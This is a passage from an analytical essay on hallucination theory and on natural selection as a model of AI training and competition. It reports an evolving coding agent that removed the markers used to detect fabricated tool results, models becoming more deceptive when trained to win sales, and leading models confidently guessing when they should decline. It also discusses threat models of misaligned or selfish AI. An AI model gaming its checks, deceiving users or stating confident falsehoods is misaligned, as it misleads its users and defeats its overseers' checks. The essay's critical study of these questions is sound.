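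The two kinds also call for different remedies. Kalai and Vempala's theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) concerns statements about the world. The paper sees no statistical reason why models must contradict a source they have been given, because one can compare the answer with the source and filter out the mistakes.

### Confabulation, fabrication and bullshit

Clinicians say that patients *confabulate* when they fill gaps in memory with invented events they believe in. Unlike *hallucination*, the word refers to a fault of recall rather than perception, and it implies no intent to deceive. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives it an operational definition. A model confabulates when its claim is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as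 the random seed. Asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model may answer KRAS G12C (correct) on one attempt and KRAS G12D on the next. The definition leaves out mistakes that a model repeats because they were in its training data, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

*Fabrication* is a good word for an invented citation, but it explains little about how the model produced it. The word usually implies intent when applied to people, since a scientist who fabricates data is guilty of misconduct.

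Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 for the term *bullshit*, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. According to LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*, they hold that models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs, so even their true statements are true by accident. This fits pre-training, which rewards likely text whether or not it is true. It fits less well with an experiment reported in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Four models declined to answer more often when the instructions gave more credit for declining, so those models track how likely an answer is to be right, though not very well.

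"Bullshit" also sounds like an accusation, but it is unclear whether it is aimed at the model or the company that trained it. People have assigned responsibility without agreeing on which word to use. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases that they believed were real. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) cites a report of an airline held liable for its chatbot's bad advice.

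### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns *arbitrary* facts, which no rule can predict, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 true statements of this kind, 200 of which appear exactly once.

1. Each of those 200 would be new to someone who had read only the other 999. About 20 percent of the statements are therefore new relative to the rest, and about 20 percent of further true statements should be new as well. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953.
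2. A *calibrated* model, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, gives statements about as much probability as they have in real text. It must therefore reserve about 20 percent for statements it has never encountered.
3. Nothing in the data shows which new statements are true. False lunches vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that 20 percent goes to falsehoods.

The result is that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

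hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training set grows and as the ratio of false to true statements rises. A model that only repeats its training data never makes a false statement, but it assigns all its probability to statements that make up only 80 percent of real ones. It is therefore miscalibrated by 20 points, and the bound drops to zero.

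The proof also assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each document states at most one fact, that nobody gives the model a prompt, and that unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. Errors in the data would probably make the model hallucinate more. The restriction to arbitrary facts limits the result more than these assumptions do. The theorem doesn't explain errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or in the titles of books and articles, which usually appear many times in the training data. Invented references, which are among the best-known hallucinations, therefore need another explanation, such as that a network stores titles less well than a database does.

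*Innovation* (2026) adds that one version of the bound becomes vacuous if the training set is too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements, though a stronger assumption about probabilities removes this problem. Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested the relationship between once-seen facts, miscalibration and hallucination in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025). They had hoped to treat the bound as an equation and measure its coefficients, but these varied a good deal with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they studied only the qualitative relationship. The theorem explains why a certain kind of error occurs but does not predict a particular model's error rate.

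Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala write that their result does not mean hallucination is inevitable. It applies to models that match the distribution of text, and developers can use post-training to move a model away from that distribution.

### From writing statements to sorting them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the theorem to models that receive prompts and may answer "I don't know". Its main idea is that anyone with a model that writes statements can also use it to sort them. To do so, one calls a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The test set is half valid statements and half random errors. If e is the share that this method sorts wrongly, then

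error rate ≥ 2e − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the threshold.

Suppose someone's birthday is missing from the training data. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose also that in the training data the answer to such a question is always a date, and that the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the method rejects every date. It classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid statements incorrectly, so e = 1/2. No answer has a probability above the threshold, so δ = 0. The bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5 percent, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7 percent.

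A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. All its output lies above the threshold, but none of the training text does, so δ = 1 and the bound falls below zero. By declining to answer, a model can therefore avoid errors without contradicting the theorem, but its output then no longer matches its training text.

Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not achieve this. If the data contain correct answers to one in ten such questions and "I don't know" for the rest, a model that matches them will also answer about one in ten, and nearly all of those answers will be wrong. Developers have to train the model to decline the questions it can't answer correctly, rather than to decline as often as the data do. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no post-training. Their trivial counterexample to any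 stronger claim is a system with a calculator and a database of questions that says "I don't know" whenever it can't look up or compute the answer.

For arbitrary facts, the lower bound on the error rate is again close to the share of facts that appear once in the training data. The corrections subtracted from that share are not always small. One is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and 0.5 for a billion. If 20 percent of birthdays appear once, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8 percent with a million examples and about 19 percent with a billion.

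In this theorem, *calibrated* means that a model's output matches the frequencies in its training text. In ordinary use, a forecaster is calibrated if their confidence matches how often their forecasts come true, and a model that declines whenever it is unsure does well by that standard. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, uses the word in something closer to the ordinary sense when it states that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate. A reader who confuses the two meanings could conclude that a model with an accurate sense of its own uncertainty must make false statements, which nobody has proved.

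### When scoring rewards guessing

Models can learn to decline, but they often guess instead, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Under ordinary scoring, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right can therefore raise a model's score and cannot lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for declining and one gave partial credit.

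Their remedy is to take points away for errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose that an error costs 3 points and declining scores zero. A model that is right with probability p can expect

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 75 percent. At 60 percent confidence it would lose 0.6 points on average, and at 90 percent it would gain 0.6. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes it worth answering only above confidence t, so a threshold of 90 percent requires a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, which is a slip, and Kalai and colleagues give 3 in the 2026 version.)

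The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly and declined the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, but if each correct answer adds one point and each error subtracts one, it scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer model scores −4.

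This shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not that they are the main reason guessing persists. GPT-5-thinking-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI made a model that declined half the questions while most benchmarks still rewarded guessing. Models also guess too much when the rules are stated. In the 2026 experiment, the instructions gave the reward for declining, yet four leading models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so each would have done better by never answering. Developers would have to change the scoring and also train models to judge their own confidence.

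### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues reach "inevitability" by a different route, which does not involve training data or calibration. They define hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a *ground-truth function*, which assigns exactly one correct answer to every possible input. The function must be computable, meaning that some program could calculate it. They then use diagonalization, a method Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. With three models and three questions, it looks like this:

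| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the bold answers on the diagonal, so every model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate model, so more training doesn't help. To make every model wrong infinitely often, one chooses a "correct" answer to question n that differs from the answers of the first n models. This requires more than two possible answers. The nth model is then wrong on question n and every later question.

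The proof is valid, but it does not connect the bottom row with the truth. If question 1 is "Is Paris in France?" and model A answers "yes", the construction makes "no" the correct answer. The same construction applies to a pocket calculator, which "hallucinates" relative to a function that makes 2 + 2 equal 5. Xu and colleagues extend the result to actual language models by stating that their formal world is part of the real one. But the theorem shows only that for every model there is *some* function it gets wrong, and that function need not describe anything people want to know.

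Some of the examples are problems people might care about. No program can always decide whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, and listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. These limits apply to all software. Programmers handle them by having a program report that it ran out of time, which amounts to answering "I don't know".

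Xu and colleagues are less strict about refusals than their definition suggests. They accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions before it answers one. But once it answers a question outside its training data, some ground-truth function makes that answer wrong. Their main theorem excludes models that use search engines, databases or other tools, because those models get information about the truth from outside the training examples.

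Later papers define their terms so that a model cannot avoid hallucination by declining to answer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) treats a refusal as a sign of "incompleteness". *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model to write a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of writing, and counts silence as a failure to complete the task. Silence is a failure, but no person could complete the equivalent task either, and someone who declines to try has not stated a falsehood.

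### Does inevitability make models unreliable?

The argument that people draw from these theorems runs as follows:

1. Every language model must hallucinate.
2. A system that must hallucinate cannot be made reliable.
3. Therefore, language models cannot be made reliable.

Xu and colleagues prove premise 1 in the sense that each model fails to match some function. Premise 2 is plausible only if "hallucinate" means stating falsehoods often enough to matter in use. The argument therefore relies on two senses of "hallucinate", an equivocation much like the one in the hospital manager's argument about a classifier that generalizes.

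Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that a model can be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still almost never be wrong in use. Suppose it fails on every question longer than a million characters and on no others. There are infinitely many such questions, but if only one question in a billion that users ask is that long, the error rate is one in a billion. They prove that, given enough good training data and some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes. This result is consistent with the diagonal theorem.

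Suzuki and colleagues' result is not very reassuring, however. They make no assumptions about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another. This makes their theorem very general, but without such relations a model can learn only by memorizing, so the data the theorem requires would have to cover nearly every question people are likely to ask. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. Even if only a tiny fraction are sensible questions, nobody could collect all the answers. Real models do better because language and the world have patterns, which neither theorem describes.

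Kalai and Vempala's theorem does concern how often models hallucinate, so it comes closer to supporting premise 1 in the sense that premise 2 needs. But its conclusion holds for base models, and most people use models after post-training, often with search. The theorem supports a narrower warning that a company that wants correct answers about one-off facts, such as the terms of a particular customer's contract, should not expect to get them by pre-training on more text. The company should have the model look the facts up or decline to answer.

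A model that always declines to answer never hallucinates, but it is useless, so reliability requires both a low error rate and enough answers. How far developers can improve one without giving up too much of the other is an empirical question. The best argument for pessimism today is the measured tendency of leading models to answer when they shouldn't.

### How often models are wrong

Kalai and colleagues' 2026 paper has results for four leading models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The models used their default settings, and this was not a controlled comparison. The table gives approximate percentages, derived from the published scores:

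| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 71 | 49 | 49 | 37 |
| Wrong | 28 | 44 | 47 | 30 |
| No answer | 1 | 7 | 4 | 33 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 28 | 47 | 49 | 45 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 97 | 86 | 92 | 48 |

Any of the rows about wrong answers could be called a "hallucination rate". Gemini 3 Pro has the fewest errors of the four models as a share of all questions or of the answers it gave. It has the most as a share of the questions it failed to answer correctly, because it almost never declined to answer. The share of given answers that were wrong is the right measure of how often to distrust an answer. The last row is more useful for finding out whether a model admits ignorance.

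The website Live in the Future lists hallucination rates for models released in 2026 on another test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience: 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. It also lists an accuracy of 57 percent for GPT-5.5. These two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so the 86 percent cannot be a share of all questions. It makes sense as a share of the 43 percent that GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly, which would mean it answered about 37 percent of all questions wrongly. The website divides 86 by 57 and reports 1.51 confident falsehoods for every correct answer, but those percentages have different denominators. If both are taken as shares of all questions, the ratio is about 0.65.

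These figures show that a leading model without the right information will often state a falsehood confidently. They don't describe everyday use, because benchmark designers choose questions that models find hard. OpenAI reports that some models get nearly 100 percent on SimpleQA.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues developed a way to detect confabulations without knowing the right answer. It uses Shannon's entropy, but calculates it over meanings instead of words:

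1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model or a similar tool judges.
3. Calculate −Σ p log p, where p is the share of the answers (or of their probability) in each group.

If ten answers to a question about the capital of France all mean Paris, they form one group and the entropy is zero. If six answers about sotorasib name KRAS G12C and four name G12D, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If no two answers were worded alike, grouping them by exact wording would give 3.3 bits in both cases, and the difference would disappear.

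The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They measured how well it ranks wrong answers above right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.790, a clear improvement over 0.691 for ordinary entropy. This means a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79 percent of the time, which is still far from reliable detection of wrong answers.

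Borrowing the term "entropy" is sound here because Shannon's conditions hold when the groups are treated as the outcomes. Unlike Fadli with "ethical entropy", Farquhar and colleagues claim only to measure uncertainty about meaning, and they checked whether this measure predicts errors. The grouping is the weakest step. In one example, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the response as a confabulation.

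The method also cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. Ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of zero, just like ten identical right ones. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore restrict their claim to confabulations. Advertising the method as a "hallucination detector" would overstate that claim.

Later methods need less computation. Jannik Kossen, one of the inventors of semantic entropy, and others trained simple probes that estimate it from a model's internal activity, which avoids generating ten answers. Kalai and colleagues used an even simpler related method in their 2026 experiment. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. Wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 percent of questions for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44 to 14 for GPT-5, from 47 to 15 for Grok 4 and from 30 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5.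 Correct answers also fell, by between 3 and 13 points. In most of the remaining errors, the model had judged its two answers consistent, so repeating the question more times would not necessarily remove them.

### Is hallucination a passing quirk?

The word "hallucination" can also reassure people. A person who hallucinates usually perceives most things correctly and may recover, so "the model hallucinated" suggests a brief lapse in an otherwise reliable system. Someone may then conclude that the next version won't have the problem.

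Part of this is true. Kalai and colleagues report that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and the two-answer check shows how much a crude method can still achieve. But the suggestion of a lapse is wrong about the mechanism, because a base model produces true and false statements by the same process, and no part of it breaks down when it invents a birthday. *LLMs and hallucination like white on rice* even calls hallucination the natural or default state of language models. That corrects the idea that hallucination is a glitch, but if the word covers everything a model writes, it no longer separates usable answers from unusable ones.

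OpenAI says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can decline to answer, and that researchers understand how they arise. It also expects that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some questions have no available answer. OpenAI sells language models, so it has an interest in calling the problem solvable, but this claim is easy to test. If developers have solved the problem, a model should decline nearly all the questions it would otherwise get wrong and still answer most of those it can get right. In the 2026 experiment, even Claude Opus 4.5, which declined most often, gave wrong answers to nearly half of the questions it did not answer correctly.

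## Natural selection as a model of AI training and competition

*Natural selection*, unlike *hallucination*, can keep its technical definition in AI because biologists define it in terms that apply to anything that varies and reproduces. Two well-known arguments about AI rely on it. One is that a trained model will not pursue the goal its developers trained it towards, as people do not pursue the spread of their genes. The other is that competition among companies will favour selfish AI.

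### Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. *Variation.* Individuals in a population differ in their traits.
2. *Differences in fitness.* Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. *Heredity.* Offspring tend to resemble their parents.

Natural selection doesn't require genes or even life. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which RNA molecules evolved resistance to a substance that slows their copying. With the substance present, ordinary molecules doubled every 4.1 minutes and resistant ones every 2.0 minutes, so the ratio of resistant to ordinary molecules would grow about 1,400-fold in 41 minutes. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have unlimited food, the one that divides faster still makes up a growing share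 of the population.

In 1970 Lewontin stated the third condition more narrowly, requiring fitness itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explains why later versions require only a heritable trait. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if its tall and short members reproduce equally well. Godfrey-Smith also applies the conditions to one trait at a time, so height evolves by selection only if height itself varies, affects reproduction and passes to offspring.

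In the same year, George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a parent's value for some trait, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. A parent's relative fitness, w, is its number of offspring divided by the average number. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E means an average over parents. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of the product wz minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) calls the first term selection and the second transmission.

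Suppose half a population has a trait (z = 1) and half lacks it (z = 0), and those with the trait have two offspring each while the others have one. The average is 1.5 offspring, so w is 4/3 for those with the trait and 2/3 for the rest. The average of wz is 1/2 × 4/3 = 2/3, so the covariance of w and z is 2/3 − 1 × 1/2 = 1/6. If every offspring has the same z as its parent, the second term is zero, and the trait's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. It then rises to 4/5 and 8/9, because the ratio of those with the trait to those without it doubles every generation.

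Now suppose that a quarter of the offspring of parents with the trait don't inherit it. For those parents Δz is −1/4, so the second term is ½ × 4/3 × (−1/4) = −1/6. This cancels the first term, so the share stays at 1/2 even though selection is as strong as before.

The equation is true by the definitions of its terms, but it cannot predict how many offspring anyone will have. Gardner reports that critics liken it to a footballer saying his team will win by scoring more goals than its opponents. He replies that this is just what someone who doesn't know the game needs to hear. Applying the equation to AI means measuring how a trait affects a model's spread and how reliably the model's successors inherit it.

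Lewontin's conditions don't guarantee change either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations in which each of two variants spreads when it is rare. Such a population settles into a stable mixture and stops evolving, although its members still vary, reproduce and inherit traits.

### Selection and gradient descent

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent. For each parameter, an algorithm calculates how much a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the parameters a small step in the directions that lower the loss. In natural selection, changes arise without this information, and the ones that turn out well persist.

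A network might have two parameters, x = 3 and y = 4, and a loss of x² + y², or 25. At that point, the loss rises six times as fast as x and eight times as fast as y. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent lowers x by 0.6 and y by 0.8, which reduces the loss to 16. A random mutation might instead raise x by 0.1 and lower y by 0.2. The loss falls to 24.05, so selection keeps the mutation, even though raising x increases the loss. Selection depends only on the loss of the whole network, which doesn't show which change helped.

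Over many mutations, however, such mistakes average out. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a procedure that adds a small random number to every parameter at each step. The procedure keeps the change if the loss does not rise, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU) if the loss rises by ΔU, where β sets how strict the selection is. The paper proves that as the mutations get smaller, the average over many runs follows gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. In simulations, the match also appeared with mutations of finite size, in both shallow and deep networks.

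The result gives the average direction of change but not its speed. In the example above, with β = 1 and σ = 0.01, the average change in y is 0.0004 per step, while the random part is typically 0.01. The accumulated systematic change takes about 600 steps to become as large as the typical accumulated random change.

This refutes the argument that selection and gradient descent must lead to different results simply because only one of them calculates a gradient. It does not show that biological evolution is a form of gradient descent. Whitelam and colleagues mutated a single network, with no population, and they state that more complicated schemes do not correspond to simple gradient descent. They also mutated the network's weights directly, whereas human genes build a brain that then learns, without specifying the strength of each connection. Much of the dispute about the first argument is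 about this difference.

### Do people show that trained AI will ignore its objective?

The argument has three premises:

1. Natural selection shaped people for inclusive genetic fitness, the spread of a person's genes through children and other relatives.
2. People do not pursue this. Many use contraception, for example.
3. Training shapes an AI system in the way that selection shaped people.
4. Therefore, a trained AI system will not pursue its training objective.

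In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares uses the comparison with evolution to support a more specific prediction. Early humans ate because they were hungry, since they could not yet reason about genetic fitness. Their descendants could, but they did not start eating for the sake of their genes. Soares expects something similar to happen with AI, in what he calls a "sharp left turn": its abilities will suddenly extend far beyond its training, but the good behaviour its developers observed will not. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky used the comparison again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

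Premise 2 is sound if it concerns what people aim at. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* asks whether readers would agree to die and have their atoms used to spread their genes as widely as possible. Hardly anyone would. One reader comments under the post that evolutionary psychologists reached a similar view in the late 1980s, describing people as having separate adaptations for food, mates and children, and no general drive for fitness. Another reader points out that if people ever colonize the galaxy, they will have spread their genes better than any other animal. A system can therefore score well on a measure without aiming at it.

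The post also distinguishes premise 2 from a much stronger claim, that the future would be bad if AI valued goodness only as much as people value genetic fitness. Someone can accept premise 2 and still reject the stronger claim.

Premise 1 is shorthand, and *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* calls it technically incorrect. In the Price equation, fitness (w) is the rate at which something spreads, while selection changes traits (z). Selection favoured hunger, sexual desire and love of children, and people in modern cities still have all three. The post's alternative title therefore suggests that evolution is evidence for *robust* generalization. One reply concedes most of these facts but still calls natural selection a reasonable analogy for a system that ends up with goals different from its training objective.

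The main dispute is over premise 3. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that evolution changes genes a little each generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. In most species, what an animal has learned disappears when it dies. People pass on some of what they learn through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. On this account, human abilities took off because culture removed a bottleneck that AI training doesn't have.

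Pope also denies that people are an example of a system that behaves well in training and badly afterwards. People who grow up in cities learn their preferences there, rather than learning them on the savanna and then moving, so the two environments are more like two training runs. Evolution never corrects a brain that is learning the wrong thing, whereas developers can correct a model throughout training.

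These objections weaken the argument considerably, but Pope concludes that evolution provides no evidence at all. He compares the human case to a car maker whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers, he argues, can learn nothing from this. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, because the mechanism is rarely identical. Under Hesse's and Bartha's criteria, the analogy depends on whether AI lacks a feature that was essential to the human result, and people disagree about which features were essential. A commenter on Pope's post notes that human abilities grew rapidly a second time, with farming and large societies, long after culture began.

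The point about training runs also depends on what counts as the system. Pope is right if it is the brain, but if it is the genome, evolution did shape one system (a set of drives and a way of learning) that now operates in an environment it never encountered. A model with fixed weights resembles neither very closely. A model that kept learning on its own, with nobody correcting it, would be more like a person in a city. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* tries to reconcile the two camps partly by how much autonomy or supervision they assume, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. Pope likewise considers it riskier for AI to keep refining its own training data than to help with ordinary research.

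Soares also makes a second argument, which does not depend on the analogy with evolution. He argues that many different tasks reward accurate reasoning, so training on almost any of them pushes a model towards it, while nothing comparable pushes a model towards its developers' goals. He accepts that people, unlike natural selection, can foresee such problems and adjust the training. But he does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as much evidence either way, and he concedes that sceptics may remain unconvinced until it is too late.

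Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven advances in capability, and expects that no advance would badly damage any technique. He proposes that researchers test this on pairs chosen at random from the 88 combinations, which could make progress sooner. Work on trained networks is already more informative than evolution. Experiments on emergent misalignment, for instance, show that training can have broad, unintended effects, whether or not a genome is like a neural network.

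### Will competition produce selfish AI?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies selection to AI systems as a population instead of to the training of one model:

1. AI systems vary, inherit features from earlier systems and spread at different rates, so natural selection acts on them.
2. Competition between companies and between countries may make selection stronger than efforts to keep AI safe.
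3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, and the exceptions, such as kindness to relatives, do not protect people from AI.
4. Therefore, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and states that Lewontin's conditions apply to AI. Checking this claim requires defining the individuals. When a company runs a model on thousands of servers, the copies are identical, so there is no variation among them for selection to act on. It is more useful to treat each version of a model as an individual and its share of use as its success.

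*Variation* exists, since companies offer many models and customers adapt them further. Hendrycks imagines one business telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught. But the models must vary in the trait in question. If all the models on the market were equally honest, honesty could not evolve by selection among them.

*Heredity* is perfect when someone copies a file, and strong when a developer fine-tunes an existing model. Models trained from scratch still reuse data, code and methods. Hendrycks accepts any similarity between successive versions as heredity. Godfrey-Smith requires offspring to resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population. If all companies train on much the same text and copy each other's methods, a new model may be about as similar to its rivals as to its predecessor, which would make heredity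 weak.

Developers also change which traits a model passes on to its successor. If they notice that a model flatters its users, they can train the next one not to. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term, which in the example above cancelled a twofold advantage when only a quarter of the offspring lost the trait. But developers can correct only the faults they find. Hendrycks's strongest point is that training against deception removes the deception people detect, so a model that deceives without being caught may pass that trait on.

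*Differences in fitness* exist too, because customers prefer some models and companies retire others. The conclusion depends on whether selfish models do better. Hendrycks argues that more capable but less transparent systems have repeatedly won, as when deep learning replaced rule-based programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue. But some safer traits have also succeeded in the market. Few people use base models today, because models trained to follow instructions are more useful.

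Hendrycks also predicts that people will resist giving up AI systems they are fond of. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Users' attachment kept the model in ChatGPT for about six more months, until OpenAI retired it in February 2026.

How fast a trait spreads depends on how quickly generations pass. Suppose that 1 percent of models deceive their users, and that this gains them 10 percent more use than honest models in each generation. The ratio of deceptive to honest models then grows by a factor of 1.1 per generation, and deceptive models reach half of the total after about 48 generations. If a generation lasts six months, that takes 24 years. Hendrycks expects that AI systems may eventually design their successors in minutes, and with five-minute generations the same spread would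 take four hours. But if testers catch and withdraw more than about 9 percent of the deceptive models in each generation, the deceptive share shrinks no matter how short the generations are.

Two experiments from 2025 provide some evidence about what selection and competition reward. Jenny Zhang and colleagues built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a population of coding agents that rewrite their own software and clearly meet all three conditions for natural selection. Agents that scored well on a benchmark were more likely to become parents, and the best score rose from 20 to 50 percent. In a separate test, the researchers scored agents on whether they made up tool results. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect made-up results.

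Batu El and James Zou came closer to Hendrycks's scenario in *Moloch's Bargain*, where they trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. In the sales task, a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Real customers might notice the deception and go elsewhere, and El and Zou trained the models to compete themselves rather than observing competition between rival companies' products. But they did measure whether success and deception rise together, which the argument depends on.

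Premise 3 has a different problem. Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, with or without intent. An AI may then be selfish if it does someone's job more cheaply or helps people build AI that is harder to interpret. This makes it almost true by definition that selection favours selfishness. But the conclusion is alarming because "selfish" suggests deception and a desire for power. Hendrycks acknowledges in an appendix that selfishness as he defines it need not involve power-seeking or self-preservation, so the claims that AIs will seek power and that they will try to preserve themselves each need separate evidence.

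Some readers will object that people choose which AI to build, so the selection is artificial. Hendrycks answers that competition largely dictates their choices, and cites Godfrey-Smith's view that biology has no theoretical need for a distinction between natural and artificial selection. This is a fair reply, but if "natural selection" includes every choice a company makes, the term no longer implies that nobody is in control. Dog breeders also practise selection, and they get the traits they choose. Hendrycks notes that regulations affect which car designs succeed, and a law that kept deceptive models off the market would likewise affect which AI models succeed.

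### Evolution as a possibility, a data point and a law

A single case, such as human evolution, is enough to prove that something is possible. Human evolution refutes the claim that a process which rewards one result can produce only systems that aim at that result. It also shows that selection can produce general intelligence without any understanding of it. But it doesn't show how likely either outcome is when developers design the process and can inspect its results.

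Evolution can also serve as one data point. Soares calls it the one real example of intelligence being developed. A rule proposed by Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much one example is worth. Someone who has no idea how often a process leads to a given outcome, and then sees that outcome once, should raise their estimate of the chance of seeing it next time from 1/2 to 2/3. This assumes that the next case is of the same kind. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance that AI training is relevantly similar to evolution should say about 58 percent, the average of the two figures. Developers have since trained a great many neural networks, which are much closer to future AI than our ancestors are.

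Hendrycks uses evolution as a law. He writes that selection is certain once its basic conditions hold, and that only its intensity is in question. But the law also leaves open which traits selection favors. His examples of things that evolve by selection include car designs, legal systems and musical genres, and he does not suggest that they all threaten humanity. The law does support a conditional forecast that deception will become more common if deceptive models gain more use than honest ones and their successors inherit more of the deception than developers remove. To turn this into a prediction, researchers would need to measure both the advantage deceptive models have and the rate at which developers remove deception, using models that real customers use.

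## How to audit a borrowed term

Auditing an argument that depends on a borrowed term takes seven steps. Before starting, it helps to delete every sentence that contains the term. If the conclusion still follows, as it does for Liu's message-checking protocol without the word "entropy", the term adds nothing to the argument and needs no audit.

1. *Write out the claim* as numbered premises and a conclusion. A word can change its meaning unnoticed over several pages, but rarely in a list of four short sentences. The risk is that the auditor writes down a sillier argument than the original, so the author should be able to accept the list.
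2. *State the source definition and its conditions*, because the results depend on them. Many fields have several definitions of the same word, and an auditor who always picks the strictest can sink almost any claim. The right one is whichever definition the borrowed result relies on.
3. *Match each variable to something measurable in the AI system.* Without this, nobody can check the conditions. But people can nearly always find something to measure, and it may have little to do with the variable. Fadli measured how varied a model's behaviour was and called the result ethical.
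4. *Check each condition* and mark it true, false or unknown. The usual mistake is to count "unknown" as one of the other two. A false condition removes only the results that depend on it, so a Hopfield network with asymmetric weights loses the proof that it settles but may settle anyway.
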